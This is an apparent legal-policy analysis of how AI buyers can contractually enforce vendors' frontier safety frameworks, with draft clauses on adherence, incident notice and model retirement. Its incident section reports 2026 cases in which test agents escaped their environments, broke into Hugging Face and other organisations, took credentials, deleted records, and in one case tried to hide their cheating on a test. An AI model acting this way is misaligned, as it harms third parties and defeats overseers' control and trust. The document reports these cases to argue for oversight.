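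Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and describes how Google plans to detect when a model reaches them and respond. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, approves of the stricter security standard but criticises the thin governance section and the reliance on Google's own judgement.

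### Promises that developers loosened or dropped

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to define the tests for each higher safety level in advance | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped testing for the danger that models manipulate people, and reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival does | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop | Looser |
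| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up its unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Introduced Risk Reports and the roadmap | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, demand an outside review of a Risk Report | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Raised a security standard | Stricter |
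| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with manipulation through its terms of service instead, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. That made customers responsible for part of what OpenAI's own testing had covered.

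The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a rule about when it could deploy models. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from a dangerous capability or already had the required safeguards. Anthropic dropped the rule because it feared that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

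GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the change qualified support because honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people had little legal recourse. California courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract, but Anthropic has always called its policy a living document.

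### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. A model is "highly capable", roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches their safety measures.

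Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is the most likely case. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a different exception, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google likewise wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

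A buyer that incorporates one of these frameworks also accepts its exceptions. For example, if a rival released a dangerous model, OpenAI could lower its safeguards without breaking its promise to the buyer.

Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. But it took these steps voluntarily and could abandon them without breaching any contract.

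### Which duties are worth copying

A promise is easier to enforce if an outsider can tell whether the vendor kept it. Many of the frameworks' central standards are too vague for that. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hardly specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work. An arbitrator would struggle to rule that a safeguard reduced a risk by too little.

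A buyer can choose the duties that are easier to check. The following could go into a schedule attached to a contract with Anthropic:

| Duty | How a buyer could check it |
|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report at least every six months | Easily, from the publication dates |
| Test each new top model for dangerous capabilities before release, and publish the results by the release date | Publication is easy to check, but the test dates must come from the vendor |
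| Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | Only if the vendor discloses when it made the finding |
| Keep protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as today's | With difficulty, unless an outside tester compares them |
| Commission an outside review of compliance every year | Easily, if the buyer receives the findings |
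| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves AI capabilities | Only from the vendor's records |

The second duty is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which requires the analysis only if Anthropic decides that the new model is significantly more capable. The last duty comes from Amodei's essay rather than the policy.

Anthropic's roadmap shows that a developer can write a safety goal precisely. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to find flaws in those safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October. Anthropic judged its own success, but a contract could assign that judgment to someone else.

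### A draft clause

A buyer could add the schedule to a signed order form or amendment with this clause:

> (1) Vendor will perform the duties in the attached schedule for every model that it trains, uses internally or releases, whether or not Buyer has access to the model. (2) A change to Vendor's safety framework does not change the schedule, and Vendor's interpretation of the schedule does not bind Buyer. (3) On signing and every six months afterwards, a senior officer of Vendor will certify that Vendor has performed these duties since the last certificate (or, in the first certificate, for the past year) and will list every exception. Vendor will give Buyer the findings of any outside review of its compliance. (4) If Vendor commits more than a minor breach of the schedule, or if a certificate is late or materially false, Buyer may terminate within 90 days of learning of it, even if Buyer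 has lost nothing and Vendor has corrected the problem. Vendor will then refund prepaid fees for the unused period and cancel the remaining minimum commitment. (5) This clause prevails over every other part of the agreement, including later versions.

The second paragraph is there because Anthropic's policy lets the company's board change the policy and lets its Responsible Scaling Officer make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a contract only attached version 3.4, Anthropic could argue that it had followed the policy by changing it, or that the officer's reading settled what the policy required.

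The fifth paragraph guards against Anthropic's entire-agreement clause, which replaces every understanding outside its terms.

Anthropic's policy also requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. A large buyer could send its draft contract to that officer, who may be more interested in it than the sales team would be.

No such clause appears in either vendor's standard agreement or in OpenAI's federal and California State University contracts, though a private company may have an unpublished one.

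### A fixed version or the latest one?

Suppose a company signed a three-year contract with Anthropic on 1 June 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework was in force. Anthropic's obligations to the company by July 2026 would depend on exactly how the contract referred to the framework.

| Wording | What Anthropic would owe |
|---|---|
| "the attached version of the framework" | The old rule: no deployment without the required safeguards |
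| "the framework, as amended" | Version 3.4, with no such rule |
| "the framework, as amended, but Buyer may leave if Vendor weakens a listed duty" | Version 3.4, but the company could have left in February 2026 |

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. A contract that holds Anthropic to the policy "as amended" therefore gives the buyer little more than a promise that Anthropic will follow whichever version is current. The promise still has some value, because Anthropic would have to announce a weaker rule before relying on it.

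A contract that fixes one version of the framework protects the buyer best, but the vendor has a serious objection. Anthropic can store data differently for each customer, but any testing it does on a model applies to every customer who uses that model. If hundreds of customers had fixed different versions, the strictest version would in effect govern the whole company.

The draft clause reduces this problem by holding only a few duties fixed. If the vendor still refuses, the third wording in the table is a reasonable compromise. A medium-sized company is much more likely to get it than a veto over Anthropic's safety policy.

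### A promise to comply or a warranty of past compliance?

A warranty of past compliance is easier for the vendor to give than a promise of future compliance, because the vendor knows the facts when it signs. If it has missed a deadline, it can list the failure as an exception to the warranty, so the buyer still learns about it.

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed some evaluations under its safety framework three days late. A buyer would not normally want to end a contract over such a delay, so the draft clause excludes minor breaches.

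A warranty given only at signature does not cover the next three years. The draft clause therefore requires a new certificate every six months, much as banks make borrowers certify regularly that they have kept to the terms of a loan. Because the vendor holds the test records, a buyer that suspects a breach may be unable to prove it. The certificate requires someone at the vendor to check those records and sign a statement. A false statement would give the buyer the right to end the contract and might also support a fraud claim.

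Certificates still depend on the vendor's honesty. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports also rely largely on self-reporting. The annual outside review would be better evidence, but Anthropic's policy does not require the company to publish the findings, so the buyer has to ask for them.

### A model released before its test

Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract on 1 January 2027 and pays $1 million in advance each year. On 1 March the vendor releases a new top model before it has finished testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It completes the tests on 20 March, finds no serious problem and publishes the results on 25 March. The bank wants to end the contract at the end of the month.

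| Contract | The bank's position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms | No breach. The bank may leave but has no right to a refund |
| Standard terms plus a bare promise to test before release | A breach, but no damages, and probably no right to terminate for cause |
| Standard terms plus the draft clause | The bank may leave, gets back $750,000 and does not owe the remaining $2 million |

Anthropic's terms give a party 30 days to cure a material breach, so in the second case the vendor would say that it cured the breach by publishing the results after 24 days. The bank would answer that nobody can undo the release of an untested model. Even if the bank won that argument, it would have no loss to claim, so the liability cap would not matter.

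The bank could try to negotiate a fixed payment for each breach. California courts refuse to enforce such a payment if it bears no reasonable relationship to the losses the parties could have expected, as the state's supreme court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998). If the expected loss is close to zero, a payment of $500,000 would look like a penalty, so a right to stop buying is safer.

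Section J.3 of Anthropic's terms also lets either party seek equitable relief, such as an injunction ordering the other to keep a promise. California law allows an injunction when money would be an inadequate remedy, which helps the bank because it has no financial loss to recover. But a judge might doubt that a bank needs a court order about biological weapons tests, and the vendor would probably have finished the tests by the time of a hearing.

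The bank probably wouldn't leave if its software depended on the vendor and the tests had gone well. The clause matters more before the release, because going ahead three weeks early would put $2.75 million of the vendor's revenue at risk. If 200 customers had the same clause and contract size, the amount would be $550 million, and someone at the vendor would have a commercial reason to wait for the tests.

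### Models that the vendor uses but does not sell

A standard agreement covers the services a customer buys, so it leaves out any model that the vendor uses only internally. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was not on sale. Anthropic writes in its policy that the risk of sabotage by AI systems is, for now, likely to be greatest inside major AI companies, where models could influence how the company trains their successors.

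OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. An ordinary service contract covers only external deployment, so it leaves out the safeguards for the first two stages. Anthropic's pause on releases could make this gap larger, because a more capable model may now be used internally for longer before customers can buy it.

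The draft clause closes this gap by covering every model that the vendor trains or uses. The vendor may object that its internal research is secret and none of the buyer's business, but Anthropic already publishes some of this information. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, the monitoring of internal use and the review before Anthropic starts using a model internally. A certificate that Anthropic followed its own process would reveal no technical details.

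A buyer has less commercial interest in the safety of a vendor's internal models than in the safety of the models it uses. It still has some, because a serious accident with an internal model could lead a regulator to shut down the vendor's other services. A buyer that gets only part of what it asks for will probably still give up the contract's paragraph on internal models first, although that paragraph may protect outsiders more than any other.

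### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws require or encourage frontier developers to have a safety framework.

| Law | Status | What it requires | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
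| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's framework requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. The framework must cover risks from internal use as well as from released models. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. Only California's attorney general can seek fines for violations.

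In the EU, the requirement for a framework comes from a voluntary code of practice rather than the AI Act itself. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise to write a safety and security framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to publish more than a summary. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover all internal use. The Act and the state laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

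Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order cannot repeal them. Lotz reported on 30 November 2026 that Washington was still debating pre-emption. A draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic in the autumn. It would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than no bill. Amodei argued in his November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

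### Does a promise to obey the law already cover this?

In section D.1, Anthropic promises to obey all laws "applicable to the provision" of its services. If SB 53 is one of them, Anthropic already owes every customer a contractual duty to follow a safety framework.

The argument is fairly good for duties connected with a release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and deploying the model is how Anthropic provides its services. The argument is weaker for internal use. A rule about how Anthropic's own researchers use an unreleased model governs Anthropic's business, but it has little to do with providing a service to a bank.

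Even where D.1 applies, it probably covers the developer's legal compliance framework rather than its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and it lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy on its page of voluntary commitments. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the legal requirements, while OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. A developer could therefore break a promise found only in the voluntary document without breaking the law or breaching D.1.

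A vendor might also argue that customers cannot use a contract to enforce a law that only the attorney general may enforce. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Health clinics had sued drug companies for overcharging them, relying on agreements between the companies and the federal government that simply repeated a statute. The Court held that because the clinics had no right to sue under the statute, they could not sue on the agreements either. A buyer of Claude is in a better position because it is a party to its own contract, but the outcome is uncertain enough that the buyer should not rely on D.1 alone.

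The remedies are also poor. The buyer would have to prove the violation, give Anthropic 30 days to correct it and then show a loss. D.1 is most useful as a defence when Anthropic claims under the buyer's indemnity.

### Does a clause add anything to the law?

A vendor could tell a buyer that the draft clause is unnecessary and would mostly add paperwork, because SB 53 already requires the vendor to publish and follow a framework. The vendor could also point out that the attorney general can investigate it with powers that no customer has, and that the law protects everyone, including people whose employers have never bought a model.

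This argument is strong for the duty to publish but weaker for the framework's contents. SB 53 leaves most of the content to the developer and lets it weaken the framework as long as it publishes its reasons. A contract can hold the vendor to a duty for three years and can include voluntary steps, such as the 14-day wait, that a developer may leave out of the framework the law requires.

California's fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the highest fine for a single violation, in about eight minutes, and losing the bank in the example would cost it more than that. An EU fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be much larger, about $2 billion at the same rate.

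A specific clause would probably survive federal pre-emption too. If Congress displaced SB 53, a promise to obey applicable laws would no longer cover that law's requirements, but a developer that had promised to publish a Risk Report every six months would still have to do so. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the US Supreme Court let customers sue an airline for breaking its own promises, even though federal law barred states from regulating airline services. A new AI law could be worded differently, but Congress rarely cancels commitments that companies have voluntarily made to their customers.

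Customers may also influence developers they don't buy from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a new hire, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few hires do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and that he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. A bank that chose one vendor because it accepted an adherence clause could tell the other vendors why they lost the contract.

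## Notice of safety incidents: the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

A right to end a contract over a safety failure is of little use to a customer that never learns of the failure. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had reached the internet during security tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies published their findings, but their standard agreements did not require them to tell ordinary business customers.

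### What happened and who learned of it

Developers test how well a new model can hack by giving it practice targets on a network that is supposed to be closed. They leave out some of the safeguards used on the models they sell, so that they can measure everything the model can do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or services.

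Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI was a customer, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not discover that its own models were responsible until 20 July, after a security alert on 19 July.

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. An outside testing company, Irregular, built the test environments, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, the model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic initially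 reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed.

| Incident | Developer understood what had happened | Affected organisations heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: four accounts on other services, July | By 28 July | OpenAI was still contacting them on 28 July | 28 July |
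| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident, January | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September |

The table starts when the companies understood what had happened, so both look quick. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert from a similar test and decided the test could continue. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

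Other cases became public separately. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access.

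Outsiders cannot tell how complete this list is. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that it had not disclosed how often its internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year, or whether it had told anyone about it. A week later, Anthropic reported that a search of roughly 481 million records had found no other case as severe as the four.

### The European Commission's response

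The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

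By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, perhaps in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers these incidents.

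The Commission also asked whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU. If a regulator that can impose large fines has to ask for this basic fact, an ordinary customer is unlikely to learn it without a contractual right to be told.

### Did customers have a right to be told?

Both vendors put their duty to report breaches in their data processing addenda, so it depends on whose data a breach affects.

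Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) requires the company to notify the customer in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of a "Security Breach", meaning a breach of Anthropic's security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data submitted through the service by or for the customer. Anthropic must also investigate and, where reasonably possible, say roughly how many people and records the breach affects, what the consequences may be and what it is doing about them.

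OpenAI's addendum requires notice "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. Its definition is broader in that it expressly covers breaches at OpenAI's subcontractors and other companies acting for it. A European customer needs to hear quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives it only 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to its data protection authority.

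The 2026 incidents did not trigger either duty, because the agents never reached customer data held by OpenAI or Anthropic. Even a customer that was a victim might have had no contractual right to notice. Suppose a software company pays for Claude, and during a test Claude breaks into the company's database. The company never submitted that database through Anthropic's service, so the addendum does not cover the stolen records.

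The main agreements don't require a vendor to report that its model has broken into someone else's systems. The 72-hour reporting duties that OpenAI accepted for federal agencies and California State University concern only data.

### The Mixpanel breach of November 2025

OpenAI's customers received direct notice of a much less dangerous event because it exposed their data. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for API customers. The attacker copied names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but no prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details.

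According to OpenAI's public notice, Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating. It gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published the notice the next day, said it was informing affected organisations, administrators and users directly, and stopped using Mixpanel.

Customers therefore learned of the breach about one day after OpenAI received the dataset, but 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the attack. A 48-hour limit might not have helped, because OpenAI could have argued that it became aware of a breach only on 25 November, when it could see whose details the attacker had copied. A customer would have answered that the 48 hours began when Mixpanel first mentioned its investigation. A notice clause should state how much the vendor must know before the notice period starts.

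OpenAI may also have done more than its contract required. The addendum covers personal data that OpenAI processes on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI arguably collected these account details for its own purposes.

### What developers must report to authorities

The three laws on safety frameworks also cover incident reports to governments, but none of them requires the developer to tell its customers.

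| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
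| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

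SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception by a model is reportable only if the model used it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's duty generally starts at 10^25.

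The EU's code of practice gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

It is unclear whether the 2026 incidents met any of these thresholds. Nobody reported deaths or injuries. OpenAI's case might fall under California's deception category, because OpenAI's technical report says the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating. But California would also have to find a materially higher catastrophic risk. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence. In the EU, the five-day deadline could apply to a serious cyberattack by a model, unless the research exemption covers it.

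Customers will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. The EU's authorities must protect companies' confidential information. A bank that relies on the law might read months later that an unnamed developer had a certain type of incident.

### A clause on incident notice

If a notice clause covered only serious harm from models that the buyer had bought, it would have missed most of what happened in 2026. A buyer could ask for this instead:

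> (1) A "Safety Incident" occurs when a model that Vendor trains, tests, uses or supplies (a) gains unauthorised access to anyone else's systems or data, (b) gets around a control meant to keep it off the internet, or (c) causes or materially contributes to a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million of damage. This includes incidents during tests by outside organisations, and incidents with models that Buyer does not use.
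>
> (2) Vendor will email Buyer within 72 hours after any member of its staff has good reason to believe a Safety Incident has occurred. One notice may cover related events.
>
> (3) The notice will state what happened and when, which models were involved, whether Buyer has access to any of them, whether the incident affected Buyer's data or systems, and what Buyer should do. Vendor may withhold the names of affected organisations and details that would help an attacker.
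>
> (4) Vendor will send an update every 14 days until its investigation ends, and will correct any material error within 72 hours of finding it. Within 60 days of the first notice, it will report the cause, the date its staff first saw signs of the incident, and what it has changed.
>
> (5) Vendor will search its test records for Safety Incidents at least every three months. A notice is not an admission of fault.
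>
> (6) If Vendor misses a deadline by more than two days or knowingly gives false information, Buyer may terminate for cause within 90 days of learning of it. Vendor will then refund prepaid fees for the unused period and cancel the remaining minimum commitment.

The vendors already accept similar terms for data breaches. Anthropic's addendum requires a notice with much the same contents and states that giving notice is not an admission of fault. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) provides a small precedent for follow-up, since it requires OpenAI's suppliers to review their security programmes early if a security incident prompts it.

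The words "any member of its staff" in the second paragraph would have made notice due much earlier. Someone at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission around 26 May, so notice would have been due by about the end of May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the deadline ran only from when OpenAI's security team linked its models to the break-in, notice would have been due on 23 July, two days after the public announcement. The stricter wording also gives the vendor a reason to have staff report early signs, which did not happen effectively at OpenAI.

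### How the clause would have worked for Anthropic's incidents

Suppose a bank had this clause and ran software agents on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models involved.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Anthropic would have owed the bank |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents | No notice yet, because nobody at Anthropic knew |
| 24 July | Anthropic had identified all three | The 72 hours start, if they had not started the day before |
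| 27 July | Anthropic began telling the affected organisations | The first notice |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public | Nothing new |
| August or early September | Anthropic found the fourth incident | A new notice within 72 hours |
| 9 September | Anthropic published the fourth incident and corrected its July account | Both should already have reached the bank |
| 25 September | | The final report on the first three |

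The bank would have heard three days before the public. It might have cut its agents' internet access until it knew more, or it might reasonably have done nothing, since Anthropic said the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked this behaviour.

The follow-up would have been more useful to the bank than the three days. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with how the models behave. By September, it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless. It also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July. A bank that read only the July account could have concluded that the fault lay in a badly configured test and had little to do with the model it was using.

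The quarterly search might have uncovered the January incident by spring, although a search can fail, as Anthropic's first one did. Without this duty, a deadline that starts at discovery would give a vendor an incentive not to search. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement, and its standard agreement at the time had no clause that would have penalised it for never searching.

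### Confidentiality, security and too many notices

The clause lets the vendor withhold the names of affected organisations, as Anthropic did in its July account, because the vendor may have promised them not to reveal the break-in. The ordinary confidentiality terms in both standard agreements would probably cover the notice, but the buyer should keep the right to share it with regulators, insurers and any of its own customers who are at risk. If the vendor's shares trade publicly, a bank would also have to keep the notice from its traders.

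Early notice could help attackers if it described an unfixed flaw. But OpenAI (2026) published a general account on 21 July while the maker of the affected software was still working on a fix. A customer deciding whether to restrict its agents needs to know which model was involved and what it did, but seldom needs the technical details of how it did it. The buyer could also let the vendor delay a notice if the police request the delay in writing. A notice to thousands of customers will probably leak, so the vendor should write it as if it were public.

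The first part of the definition would have produced few notices, since Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs. The second part could produce more, because models under test often look for ways around obstacles, but it would not cover every flaw in a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models exploited several misconfigurations without compromising anything outside the test environment. Many of these would not count unless the model got around a control and reached the internet. If the vendor still objected to the number of notices, the buyer could accept a quarterly list of incidents that fall only under the second part, but the buyer would then lose the kind of early warning that OpenAI's staff had in May.

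Some vendors may fear that customers will leave after every notice. The clause lets a customer terminate only if the vendor reported an incident late or dishonestly, not merely because an incident happened. A vendor with thousands of customers may find it easier to publish each notice and email the link. The buyer should accept this, because organisations that have never bought a model could then protect themselves too.

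## Advance notice when a model is changed or retired

A vendor chooses when to change or retire a model, so it can give buyers advance notice, unlike with a safety incident, which may surprise the vendor too. OpenAI is retiring the last general versions of GPT-4o with half the notice that its policy describes. OpenAI's standard agreement does not require notice of a change whose only effect is to make a model more dangerous.

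### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages, and the notice depended on how a customer used it.

| What ended | Announced | Ended or ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat version in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | Three months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| The May 2024 version in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Six months |
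| The August and November 2024 versions in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Three months |

OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Business customers could keep GPT-4o for seven more weeks in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that OpenAI automatically moves GPTs that use retired models to a newer one. If a company did nothing, its staff would therefore have started getting answers from a different model.

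Companies that built software on the API have to act, because their requests will fail after 14 January. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per unit of text but reasons before it answers, which can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older software. Fine-tuned models, which customers trained further on their own examples, stop on the same day. Customers can't easily make new ones either, as Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the date it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January to 15 December.

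In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance required a faster timeline. The October shutdown announcement gave three months' notice and no reason. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

No public report names a company that obtained its own extension to a model's shutdown date. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after that date by buying dedicated capacity, which is computing power reserved for one customer. A buyer that might need this should agree on the price before signing the contract.

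Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud had different dates. Microsoft retired standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026, and the software company Kore.ai had to warn its own customers in *Action Required* that their requests might fail. Microsoft moved the date for some other deployment types to 1 October, according to the change tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. The trade blog Private DevOps reports that Microsoft offered no exceptions to the October date. The November 2024 version therefore disappeared from Azure 15 weeks before OpenAI shut it down.

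Microsoft can choose to keep a model running longer. It lists GPT-4.1 as available to US government customers until October 2027, a year after the model's retirement date for commercial customers.

### What a model's name fixes

A buyer's software specifies a model by name. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version, called a snapshot. A bare name such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever snapshot the vendor chooses, and Digital Matters found that OpenAI's model pages did not identify it. A name ending in "latest" gives the vendor still more freedom. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "daybreak-blue-latest", which gives approved security teams access to models "such as GPT-5.6 Sol".

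Companies that use ChatGPT have less control. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that OpenAI moves these customers to its newest models automatically. Customers can switch some older models back on, but only for a limited time.

Even when the model version is fixed, the vendor can change the filters that check requests and replies, or send some requests to another model, without changing the name. Such a change can matter more for safety than a new version. For example, Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. If Anthropic weakened the biology safeguards, buyers would still be calling "claude-fable-5".

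On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update made replies easier to read, with fewer bullet points, and removed canvas, a writing and coding feature, from the model. The note has the same date as the change, so it gave customers no time to test. This update was probably harmless, but a vendor could use the same procedure to make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests.

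### Published retirement policies

| Company | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised versions and image models | Preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance can shorten any period |
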